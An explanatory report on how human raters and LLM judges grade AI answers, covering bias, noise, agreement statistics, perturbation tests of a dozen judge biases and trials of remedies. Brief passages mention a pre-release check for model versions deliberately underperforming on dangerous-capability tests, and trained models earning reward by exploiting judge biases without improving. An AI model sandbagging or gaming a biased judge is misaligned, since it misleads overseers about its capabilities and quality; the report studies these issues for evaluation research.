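# Evaluation failures in human raters and LLM judges, and the design remedies for each

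## How people and language models grade AI answers, and how their verdicts go wrong

A short program can grade the answer to a sum or a multiple-choice question by checking it against a key, but most of what people ask of chatbots, such as a letter to a landlord, a summary of a long document or advice about a rash, has no key. Developers and researchers therefore rely on human raters and LLM judges. Human raters may be hired annotators, subject experts or ordinary users. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, instructed to compare or score answers. In this report, "grader" means either a human rater or an LLM judge.

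LLM judges are appealing in large part because human grading is slow and expensive. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI systems on professional work, human experts took more than an hour on average to make each comparison. The use of LLM judges spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

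Some of these verdicts go into rankings. On the website Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models, compare the answers and vote for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site ranks the models from these votes with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a strength score and uses the difference between two scores to calculate the chance of a win. For the week of 16 November 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news outlet's weekly digest of the rankings, listed the top two models 7 points apart. On the usual chess-style scale, that means the leader would win about 51 votes in 100, so a small shift in how people vote could reverse the order.

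Developers also grade a model's answers before releasing it. In one such check, which the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic describing in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs that versions of the new model were refusing or deliberately underperforming. A researcher then reviewed the transcripts it flagged.

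Verdicts on AI answers have their widest effect when developers use them to train models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave up to 36 pairs to compare. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a number. The difference between two answers' numbers represents the log odds that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one, so a difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance. OpenAI then trained the language model to produce answers with high reward. Some newer methods use an LLM judge to supply the reward directly, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that models trained this way inherit the judges' biases.

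### Comparing two answers, or scoring one

In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or calls a tie. In pointwise scoring, the grader rates a single answer on a scale. Human graders use both methods. Arena's voters compare answers, while the InstructGPT contractors also scored them from 1 to 7 for overall quality and ticked boxes for specific faults, such as hallucinations (invented claims).

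An LLM judge works from a written prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses a pointwise prompt that describes the model as an expert evaluator, lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness as considerations, and requires one whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation. The pairwise version requires an answer of A, B or a tie. Either kind of prompt may also contain a rubric (a list of criteria) or a reference answer (a known correct answer for the judge to check against).

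Pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison have different weaknesses. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a judge without a reference answer struggles to score objectively because context easily sways the score. Scores are also coarse. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests whether judges can tell when an assistant uses a user's history appropriately, scores from 1 to 5 were tied for about 36% of matched pairs. Comparisons separate close answers better, but the number of pairings grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. A comparison also doesn't show whether either answer is good, which matters for school feedback and rubric-based marking, which *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives as typical uses of pointwise scoring.

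Asking a judge to compare two answers can also produce a winner when the judge rates them almost equally. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models judge pairs of strong answers, and they often picked winners where their own separate scores differed by a fraction of a point. When answers are that close, an irrelevant feature can more easily decide the verdict. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that such features changed the outcome of comparisons more often than they changed scores.

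### Bias, noise and agreement

A grader's errors can be consistent, which is called bias, or erratic, which is called noise. Suppose an answer deserves 6 out of 10 and two graders each mark it five times, with no memory of their earlier marks. Grader X gives 8 every time, so X has a bias of +2 and no noise. Grader Y gives 4, 8, 6, 7 and 5. These marks average exactly 6, so Y has no bias, but a typical single mark from Y misses by about 1.4 points. Averaging reduces noise but not bias, so the mean of twenty marks from Y would typically miss by only 0.3 points, while the mean of twenty from X would still be 2 points too high.

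Social scientists know this as the difference between validity and reliability, and Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, apply their vocabulary to LLM judges: systematic error damages validity, random error damages reliability. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the same idea as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

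Bias is a greater worry than noise in training because it doesn't cancel out over many answers, as noise tends to. A model can therefore raise its reward by producing what the grader is biased toward, without improving its answers.

A bias that adds 2 points to every answer makes only the pass mark wrong, but one that adds 2 points only to long answers can also make the ranking wrong. A grader whose average mark is too low can still track human marks better than one whose average is closer. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), GPT-6 Sol marked student projects an average of 48 points out of 100 below the teaching assistants, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 6 points below. Yet GPT-6 Sol's marks correlated better with the teaching assistants' marks (0.61) than Claude Haiku 4.5's did (0.46).

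To measure noise, researchers have the same items graded again. One measure for comparisons is the flip rate, the share of repeats that go against the majority. For example, 43 votes for A and 7 for B give a flip rate of 14%. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between repeats, so the flips in that experiment mix noise with any preference for a position. If the order stays fixed, a judge that always picks the first answer would look perfectly reliable, which Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) call the consistency–bias paradox in *Reliability without Validity*.

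More often, researchers check a grader against another grader, and here chance gets in the way. Imagine that a human rater and an LLM judge each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater: pass | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater: fail | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers (70 passes and 10 fails), which sounds good. But both pass 80% of everything. If each handed out passes at random at that rate, they would both pass an answer 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and so agree on 68 answers in 100 without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa asks how much of the remaining room for agreement the two graders actually fill:

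kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. If both graders had passed half of the answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% would have given a kappa of 0.6. The same raw agreement can therefore give different kappas, depending on how often each grader passes answers.

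On MT-Bench, a collection of answer pairs with human verdicts, Norman and colleagues found 85% agreement but a kappa of about 0.48. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Part of the gap probably comes from ties, since the raw percentage leaves out items that people called a tie.

### Twelve ways to go wrong

Several names in the table below come from psychology, by way of catalogues of LLM-judge failures. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) defined six biases in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, and Ye and colleagues extended the list to twelve. Ye and colleagues use deliberately crude examples. One answer wrongly states that 3.11 is greater than 3.8. They test for authority bias by attaching an invented textbook citation to this answer, and for conformity by telling the judge that 90% of people think it is better. The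 table also includes failures, such as fatigue, that researchers first noticed in people.

| Failure | What it is | How it shows in people | How it shows in models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position bias | Favouring an answer because of where it appears | Raters lean towards the answer they read first, or last | The verdict changes when the two answers trade places |
| Verbosity bias | Favouring an answer because it is longer (some graders lean the other way) | Raters take length for effort or completeness | Padding that adds no information wins the comparison |
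| Formatting bias | Favouring headings, lists or bold type over what they contain | A tidy layout passes for careful thought | The same content scores higher with bullet points |
| Authority bias | Trusting a claim because of a citation, title or famous name | Raters accept a footnote without opening the source | An invented reference helps a wrong answer |
| Conformity | Moving towards what others supposedly think; "bandwagon bias" in tests of LLM judges | Raters who see earlier votes drift towards them | A line in the prompt about the majority view shifts the verdict |
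| Overconfidence | Being surer of one's verdicts than their accuracy warrants | Raters call themselves certain and turn out wrong | The judge attaches 95% confidence to verdicts that are right far less often |
| Fatigue and overload | Grading worse as the work piles up | Late in a session, raters hurry or repeat the same mark | Quality drops when one prompt holds too much text or too many items |
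| Subjectivity | Disagreement over questions with no single right verdict | Careful raters split along lines of taste or values | Judges split too, or one judge's taste passes for the answer |
| Knowledge gaps | Not knowing enough to tell right from wrong | A layperson cannot check a diagnosis or a proof | The judge lacks the facts, or follows a wrong answer to a problem it can solve |
| Cultural bias | Treating the norms of one culture or language as the standard | Raters mark down manners or opinions foreign to them | The judge favours dominant viewpoints and is less dependable in some languages |
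| Hallucination trust | Accepting invented or false claims because they read well | Fluent, assured prose puts raters off checking | A confident tone earns marks that the content does not deserve |
| Self-preference | Favouring one's own answers, or answers that resemble them | Raters mark up ideas close to their own | The judge gives higher marks to text from its own model family |

Remedies have a table of their own at the very end, after the evidence for them.

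The rows overlap. A long answer with headings and a citation may trigger three biases at once, and hallucination trust is hard to tell from a knowledge gap when the grader could not have checked the claim. The distinction is still useful because graders also miss errors that they have the knowledge to catch. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge wrong answers to elementary maths questions. The model could solve such a question when they asked it separately, but as a judge it followed the answers it was shown. A different mechanism could explain self-preference. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, suggest that a judge in effect equates quality with how probable it finds each word, which would favour the output of related models.

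Subjectivity is only partly a fault in the grader, because it also depends on the question. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, three experts agreed almost perfectly when they checked computed values, required fields and similar facts. But in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers picked the best of four short texts and agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. Poor instructions are unlikely to explain the disagreement, since the researchers had designed the task themselves. Many of the texts were alike, and the question had no clear right answer.

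Some disagreement still comes from mistakes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 95% on those they had discussed. Discussion must have corrected some oversights, but it may also have led some researchers to conform.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

In a perturbation test, researchers change one feature that should not affect the verdict and check whether it does. If the edit does not change the answer's quality, a changed verdict is good evidence that the judge is biased on those items, but it does not show how often the bias matters in ordinary use. A trial of a remedy compares the grader's verdicts with and without the fix. Experiments on people can establish causes if the researchers assign raters to conditions at random, but usually for only one task and one pool of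 participants. Annotation logs, the records of real grading jobs, cover long hours and many raters, but they cannot separate the effects of tiredness from those of harder items late in the queue unless someone shuffled the items. Agreement studies measure how closely graders agree, but graders who share a bias can also agree closely. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) repeats a caution from earlier work that uncertain human labels can make a machine look human-level. A deployed system, such as a public leaderboard, shows that a design is workable at scale but seldom has a comparison group. Statistical theory gives exact results, but they hold only to the extent that its assumptions do.

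Perturbation tests can show that a judge has position bias, but they don't show which remedy works. A remedy can also remove the bias without making the verdicts more accurate. For example, a judge that called every pair a tie would have no position bias, but its verdicts would be useless. When Zheng and colleagues put worked examples into GPT-4's prompt, its verdicts became more consistent across the two answer orders, but the researchers cautioned that consistency may not mean accuracy and that the examples might introduce new biases. A convincing trial therefore measures whether the remedy makes verdicts correct more often, using answers whose quality has been established independently.

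## Tests that change one irrelevant feature and watch an LLM judge's verdict

A perturbation test starts with a question and two answers, one of which the experimenters already know is better. They ask a judge to compare the answers and record the verdict. Then they change one thing that should not matter, such as adding an invented citation to the worse answer, and ask again. The rest of the prompt stays the same, so any change in the verdict comes from either the edit or chance. Careful experimenters also send the original prompt a second time to see whether the verdict changes without the edit.

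### From one bias to twelve

The simplest test is to swap the order of the two answers. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare Vicuna-13B's and ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions. The prompt told both judges not to let the order affect them. GPT-4 picked Vicuna on 51.3% of the questions when Vicuna's answer came first and on 23.8% when the same answer came second. ChatGPT favored the second answer, and much more strongly, picking Vicuna on 2.5% of the questions when its answer came first and on 82.5% when it came second.

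The swap changed 46.3% of GPT-4's verdicts on that pairing, but only 5% when Vicuna was compared with Alpaca-13B, a weaker model. Order mattered mostly when the answers were close in quality.

Koo and colleagues widened the search to six biases with their benchmark, CoBBLEr. Sixteen models answered 50 questions and then judged one another's answers in pairs. For four of the biases (order, length, model names and self-preference), the researchers looked for patterns in the models' choices. For the other two, they added a sentence to the prompt, claiming for example that 85% of people preferred one answer, or that one of the systems liked oranges and apples. Ten of the sixteen models sided with the supposed majority in more than 70% of comparisons, but GPT-4 never did. In a smaller version of the test, human raters followed the majority 47% of the time, compared with 81% for Vicuna.

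Overall, Koo and colleagues found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons, but that number is hard to interpret. They counted a judge as biased when it made a certain kind of choice more often than a random chooser would, which a good judge may do for sound reasons. For example, GPT-4 preferred its own answers in 78% of comparisons, but some of those answers may have been better, since the team acknowledged that some models write better answers than others.

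CALM, a catalogue of twelve biases by Ye and colleagues, uses pairs of answers in which the better one is known and counts how many verdicts change after an edit. A language model makes the edits, such as padding an answer, rewriting it in an angry tone or inventing a book to cite, and is instructed not to change whether the answer is correct. Researchers can therefore test hundreds of items per bias without paying anyone to write them, but the test depends on how well the model followed its instructions.

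### Fifteen judges, twelve tests

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) reran the CALM tests in October 2026 on two generations of LLM judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o represent 2024, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B represent 2026.

They also tested eight typed decision models. A typed decision model returns a probability for each permitted option, such as 93% for answer A and 7% for answer B, and writes no text. Most are ordinary LLMs that a developer has retrained to output probabilities. They are appealing as judges because, at the median, a 2026 LLM judge cost 37 times as much and took six times as long.

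The answers came from two CALM datasets. The fact-related set has 533 maths and science questions. For each question, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct answers, a clear one and a worse one that was muddled or badly phrased. One of the worse answers works out the price of a pen and concludes that "it's like the pen's a dollar, dude." The alignment set has 439 questions, from coding to role play, each with two answers that the source dataset marks as preferred and rejected. Some rejected answers may be just as good as the preferred ones, which makes accuracy on this set less certain.

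Lukassen and colleagues used nine of the twelve CALM tests. The other three concern the judge's own reasoning or answers, which typed decision models don't produce. They then added three tests. One pads the better answer, one adds a citation to it, and one adds a neutral note saying that one assistant is a software engineer. This note is a control for notes that assign an assistant an identity, such as "Black" or "Female". Each judge received 13,251 altered prompts, plus 972 original prompts, each given twice.

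Three measures summarise the results:

- The **robustness rate** is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit.
- The **consistency rate** is the share that stay the same when the judge receives the original prompt again.
- The **excess** is the consistency rate minus the robustness rate, or the share of verdicts that the edit changes beyond what chance would change.

For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated 96% of its verdicts when the prompt was unchanged but only 59% when the answers were swapped. Its excess for position, the difference between these rates, is 37 percentage points.

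The robustness rate alone can mislead because a judge may change some verdicts even without the swap. Qwen3.8-27B kept 85% of its verdicts after the swap, and Clef, a typed decision model that Cloudflare made from Qwen3.8-27B, kept 86%. But Qwen also changed 9% of its verdicts when nothing had changed, while Clef changed none. Subtracting those changes leaves an excess of 6 changed verdicts per 100 for Qwen and 14 for Clef.

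The excess has a weakness too, because it can make a noisy judge look somewhat less biased than it is. Suppose an edit would change 20 verdicts in 100 and chance would change 10. If the two act independently, chance reverses about 2 of the edit's 20 changes and changes 8 of the other 80 verdicts. The experimenters then count 26 changes, subtract the 10 expected from chance, and get 16 instead of 20. For Qwen3.8-27B, the shortfall is about 18%.

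The test for "fallacy oversight" works in reverse, because the verdict should change. GPT-4-Turbo replaced the better answer's reasoning with nonsense but kept its correct result. One rewritten solution involves unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale. The excess therefore counts the verdicts that wrongly stay the same, again after allowing for chance.

Lukassen and colleagues call an effect a bias only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the excess lies above 5 verdicts per 100. Requiring only statistical significance would have been too lenient. Outside the fallacy test, 81 of the 88 combinations of a typed decision model and a test were significant, but only 43 met the stricter rule.

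| Edit | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five LLM judges of 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 | 8 to 24 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 27 |
| Famous model's name on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 | 2 to 21 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 | 2 to 14 |
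| Invented citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 | 8 to 18 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 | 8 to 38 |
| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 | 24 to 39 |
| Nonsense reasoning overlooked | 35 | 1 | 2 to 10 | 1 to 12 |
| Irrelevant note about food | 4 | 5 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 6 |
| Identity note | 4 | 3 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 9 |
| Neutral note ("software engineer") | 4 | 4 | −1 to 2 | 2 to 5 |

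The figures are excess verdicts per 100. Averaged over all twelve tests, the median 2026 judge has an excess of 9.7, which is better than GPT-3.5 Turbo (14.0) but slightly worse than GPT-4o (8.7). The average depends on which tests are included, since two of the twelve concern citations and two concern padding. Still, the newer judges have lost some biases, while other biases are new or stronger.

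### Order, majorities and famous names

Position bias has fallen the most. The excess is at most 6 per 100 in the 2026 LLM judges, compared with 37 and 21 in the 2024 judges. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the upper limit of the confidence interval is 3, so any position bias is small. For Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5, the upper limits are 10 and 9, so a moderate bias remains possible. These two judges also changed about 15% of their verdicts after a swap. Most of these changes are noise, but a single comparison is subject to both noise and bias.

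A test can hide position bias completely if it always puts the better answer first, because a judge that favours the first answer will look accurate. The released CALM data has this flaw, so Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the answers. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report in *JudgeSense* that an earlier version of their own benchmark, which they withdrew, had the same flaw. Most judges received a perfect stability score on it, but these scores reflected the layout and are not evidence for or against position bias, because a judge that always chose A was indistinguishable from a perfect one.

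The rebuilt JudgeSense tests whether rewording a judge's instructions changes its verdict, using 880 items and 25 judges. For example, one prompt asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and another whether it is "accurate". Each pair is shown in both orders. Bellibatlu and colleagues also repeat each prompt unchanged to measure how often verdicts change by chance. Claude Haiku gave a summary the same coherence rating, from 1 to 5, on 99.8% of exact repeats but on only 79.2% of reworded prompts.

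The average loss across judges was 18.1 points for coherence ratings, 5.7 for judging whether statements were true, 4.5 for choosing between two responses and 3.4 for choosing between two passages. Rewording disturbed pairwise choices about as much as a swap disturbs the 2026 judges in the other experiment, though the items and most of the judges differ. It disturbed ratings far more, but Tripathi and colleagues found that irrelevant features of the answers changed comparisons more often than scores, so neither format is more stable in general. Coherence still had the largest loss after the team reduced its ratings from five levels to two, so the extra room for disagreement on a five-point scale does not fully explain the difference. Nobody independent checked that the paired instructions mean the same thing, so a difference in meaning may explain part of the loss.

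Claimed majorities and famous names no longer count as biases in any 2026 LLM judge. The majority test adds a sentence after the answers saying that 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of people prefer the worse one. The names test replaces "Assistant B" on the worse answer with a label such as "Claude Opus 5.5" and gives the better answer the name of an older, weaker model. In response to one claimed majority of 90%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote, "Popularity is not a measure of accuracy."

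The contrast is mainly with GPT-3.5 Turbo, because GPT-4o was already below the threshold on both tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B still changed 5 or 6 verdicts per 100 beyond chance when the prompt mentioned a majority. A bare percentage is also a weak form of social pressure, and a judge that ignores it may still follow another model's actual answer.

Identity notes affected LLM judges and typed decision models no more than the software engineer note did. In real text, however, identity appears through names, dialect or subject matter, and Lukassen and colleagues warn against using their test to certify a judge as fair. Notes about food also had little effect, except that Gemini 3.8 Flash changed 7 verdicts per 100 when told that one assistant loved pasta.

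### Why it matters which answer carries the cue

An LLM judge is biased if an irrelevant cue, such as a citation, makes it choose an answer either more often or less often. A bias toward citations causes extra mistakes only when the worse answer has the citation, and a bias against them causes extra mistakes only when the better answer has it.

In the citation tests, the median typed decision model chose the better answer 66% of the time before the edit. Its accuracy rose to 81% with an invented citation on the worse answer and fell to 41% with one on the better answer. An experimenter who added citations only to worse answers might conclude that citations help the judge, when the judge was avoiding the answer with the citation. Pooling the two placements would also hide most of the effect, because the average of 81% and 41% is 61%, only 5 points below the starting figure.

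The table gives accuracy before and after each edit. The last two rows for each cue are medians.

| Cue | Judge | Before | Cue on worse answer | Cue on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| | LLM judges of 2026 | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| | Typed decision models | 66% | 81% | 41% |
| Padding | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| | LLM judges of 2026 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
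| | Typed decision models | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| Emotional tone | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 82% | 71% |
| | LLM judges of 2026 | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| | Typed decision models | 99% | 100% | 42% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favors padded answers, the classic verbosity bias. The 2026 judges penalize padding, even though their prompt includes an instruction not to let length influence them. CALM pads only the worse answer, so the new judges seem almost free of verbosity bias on its test. Their bias appears only when the better answer is padded.

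Whether the judges are wrong to punish padding is debatable. GPT-4-Turbo was told to add relevant but redundant sentences, and redundancy makes an answer slightly worse. A reader might reasonably mark the padded answer down, though perhaps not so far that a muddled answer beats it.

The same doubt applies more strongly to the citations, which are all fake and sometimes absurd. One edited answer, about the life of a bird, cites an invented 1994 interview with Nelson Mandela to support the claim that the bird leaves its nest. The better answer lost more verdicts with invented quotations like this than with invented books or web addresses. A judge may be right to distrust such an answer. The experiment shows that fake citations sway the newer judges in the opposite direction from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but a test with real sources is needed to show whether the newer judges also penalize genuine citations.

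Emotional tone has the largest effect. One angry rewrite of a correct sum, for example, includes the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?" When the better answer was rewritten to sound sad, angry or fearful, the median 2026 judge kept only 20% to 25% of its verdicts, compared with 56% after a cheerful rewrite. The excess of 29 to 38 per 100 understates this effect because half of the rewrites it averages are of the worse answer, where they change almost nothing.

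An insulting answer is arguably a worse answer. In the fact-related set, both answers are correct, and one is better only because it is clearer and more coherent. An emotional rewrite can easily make that answer less clear or coherent too. No human checked whether the rewritten answer was still the better of the two, and the results give some reason to suspect that it sometimes was not. Some rewrites changed the verdict of almost every LLM judge and others changed almost none, so the prompt accounts for about 90% of the variation in whether a verdict flips. Some items may be hard for every model, or some rewrites may have made the answer worse. Human verdicts on the same pairs could settle the question.

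### Typed decision models and the return of position bias

All eight typed decision models have a position bias, from 8 per 100 for Jev and Perplexity Decider to 24 for Tev1. As in 2023, the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. Only five of the eight are biased toward the second answer, so a user cannot correct for the bias without first testing the model.

Five of the eight also follow claimed majorities, and three follow famous names. Perplexity Decider and Clef both derive from Qwen3.8-27B, one of the LLM judges in the experiment, so they can be compared with it directly. A claimed majority changed 6 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for Qwen, but 26 and 27 for the two derived models. Something in the conversion seems to have made them more easily swayed by claimed majorities. The cause could be the retraining, the format of the request or the lack of a written explanation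 before the verdict, but the experiment cannot separate these.

The result differs for position. Swapping positions changed 14.8% of Qwen's verdicts and 13.9% of Clef's, which is no real difference. Clef has the larger excess because it is otherwise perfectly consistent, so all of its changes count as bias, while Qwen would have made many of its changes without the swap. Here the conversion removed the noise, and the judge's remaining errors are systematic.

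The probability a model gives with its verdict helps predict whether an edit will flip that verdict. Outside the tests of tone and of citations on the better answer, 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 flipped after an edit, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Most cues therefore mainly change close verdicts, as answer order did for GPT-4 in 2023. Tone is the exception, since changing it on the better answer flipped about half of even the most confident verdicts.

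An edit can also move the judge's probability without changing its verdict. In the tests of position, tone, citations on the worse answer and claimed majorities, the median model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of the prompts while its verdict stayed the same. These shifts are harmless if someone only wants to know which answer won, but if a developer uses the probability as a training reward, the model being trained can earn more reward from the cue even when the cue never changes a verdict.

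Despite these differences, the two kinds of judge tend to fail on the same prompts. Lukassen and colleagues estimated each prompt's chance of flipping a verdict, separately for typed decision models and for 2026 LLM judges, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.95. A second judge therefore adds less protection than it appears to, even if it works differently.

### Do judges prefer their own answers?

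Self-preference is harder to test than position bias because testers can't change who wrote an answer without changing the answer. A strong model that picks its own answer may be biased, or may have correctly judged that answer to be better.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate self-preference from real differences in quality by using pairs of equally good answers. Twenty models answered 100 questions. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored every answer out of 10, and the team treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with equally rated ones from other models, in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model made it both times.

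Next came a baseline. The same model judged equal pairs written entirely by others, with one answer in each pair designated in advance as the target. The self-preference score is the rate at which a model chooses its own answer minus the rate at which it chooses the target:

self-preference = own answer chosen in both orders − target chosen in both orders

LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score of the twenty models, +0.307. It chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229, choosing its own answer in only 19.3% of pairs and the target in 42.2%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others and three were close to zero.

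A score near zero does not always mean the judge is fair. Llama-3.2-3B scored −0.001, but both of its rates were 0.7%. It hardly ever chose the designated answer in both orders, whoever had written it, so the test had almost nothing to measure.

The pairs are also only approximately equal in quality. The two scoring models differed from each other by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the permitted gap of 0.25. When three human experts grouped deliberately difficult cases by quality, their groupings matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable agreement for such cases, but one answer may still be better in some "equal" pairs.

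Yang and colleagues' claim that subtracting the baseline also removes general preferences for length or style seems too strong. A model that writes long answers and favors long answers from anyone will choose its own more often than a typical target's, and so receive a positive score even if it gives its own work no special treatment.

Two other experiments reach conclusions that look incompatible. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and every one of them favoured its own. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Neither the quality of the answers nor knowledge of who wrote them explained the gap. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the raw scores of ten judges ranged from 1.09 points in favour of their own output to 0.90 points against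 it, and the apparent self-preference disappeared once the experimenters controlled for other differences. The scores did shift when the experimenters labelled a text as the judge's own or as another model's.

The results conflict partly because the experiments use different comparisons. The medical experiment compares each judge with other judges, so a judge with unusual preferences will seem to favour itself if its writing follows those preferences. Yang and colleagues compare a model's own answers with other answers that two outside models scored equally, so their result depends partly on those two models' preferences. Much of what both experiments measured could arise because a model writes and judges with the same preferences, without recognising its own work.

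The choice of remedy depends on why a judge favors its own model's answers, although that model gains an unfair advantage on a leaderboard whatever the cause. Hiding the authors' names can remove the effect of a label, but a judge that favors its own style will still favor it in an anonymous answer.

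## Trials of remedies for biased LLM judges

Experimenters can hide a model's name from a judge, but they can't hide the order, length or format of the two answers it compares. Most remedies therefore leave those features in place and change the judge's instructions, the number of verdicts it gives, or how experimenters calculate a result from its verdicts.

### Five remedies and how they work

In a position swap, the judge compares each pair twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time. An answer wins only if the judge picks it both times; otherwise, the result is a tie.

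A judge given a scoring rubric scores both answers on each criterion, such as accuracy or completeness, and also chooses a winner. The rubric is meant to make the judge give less weight to qualities that aren't on it.

Chain-of-thought prompting requires the judge to write a step-by-step comparison before giving its verdict. A language model generates each piece of text based on the text before it, so the comparison can affect the verdict only if it comes first.

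Repeated sampling runs the same prompt several times and takes the majority verdict. This reduces noise but can make a bias worse. If a judge picks the right answer from a pair 70% of the time, the majority of three independent verdicts is right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). If a bias lowers the judge's accuracy on that pair to 30%, the majority is right only 22% of the time.

These remedies can also be combined. One prompt asks for rubric scores and step-by-step reasoning, the judge answers it once with the responses in each order, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. This takes about twice as much compute as a single verdict, the same as a plain position swap.

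### Nine strategies, five judges

*Judging the Judges*, by the independent researcher Sadman Kabir Soumik, is the broadest comparison of these remedies. It tests nine strategies, including a plain baseline prompt, on five judges from the 2024 and 2025 generations. The main tables cover position swap, the rubric, reasoning and the combined prompt. Results for repeated sampling, panels, reference answers and a larger combination are in an appendix and the released data.

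The judges graded three sets of answer pairs. Their verdicts on 400 pairs from MT-Bench were compared with human verdicts of A, B or a tie. Another 200 pairs came from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other has some superficial appeal. Soumik built the remaining 375 controlled pairs, most of which isolate a single feature, to measure each judge's biases.

One group of controlled pairs presents the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a simple way of marking headings, lists and bold type. Another sets a short answer against a version almost three times as long that adds no facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the feature being tested, such as Markdown or extra length, minus the share against it, so 0 means no overall preference and +1 means the judge always favours the feature.

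| Grader | Formatting bias (+ favours Markdown) | Verbosity bias (+ favours longer) | Chose Markdown in the human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |
| Two people | | | 57% |

Formatting bias was the largest bias in every judge except Llama, whose verbosity bias was slightly larger. It also varied by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude always chose Markdown for maths questions, but Claude showed no preference for creative writing. Headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to follow, so a preference for them is not necessarily a bias.

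As a human check, Soumik and a volunteer read 30 of the pairs with the formatting displayed, and chose Markdown 63% and 50% of the time. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about what chance would give. Two people, one of them the experimenter, are too few to measure what readers in general prefer, but the 40-point gap between them and Gemini 2.5 Pro is too wide for sampling error alone to explain. The gap for Llama is larger than it appears in the table, because Llama called many pairs ties and chose plain prose in only 3% of the pairs, while the two people chose prose in 43%.

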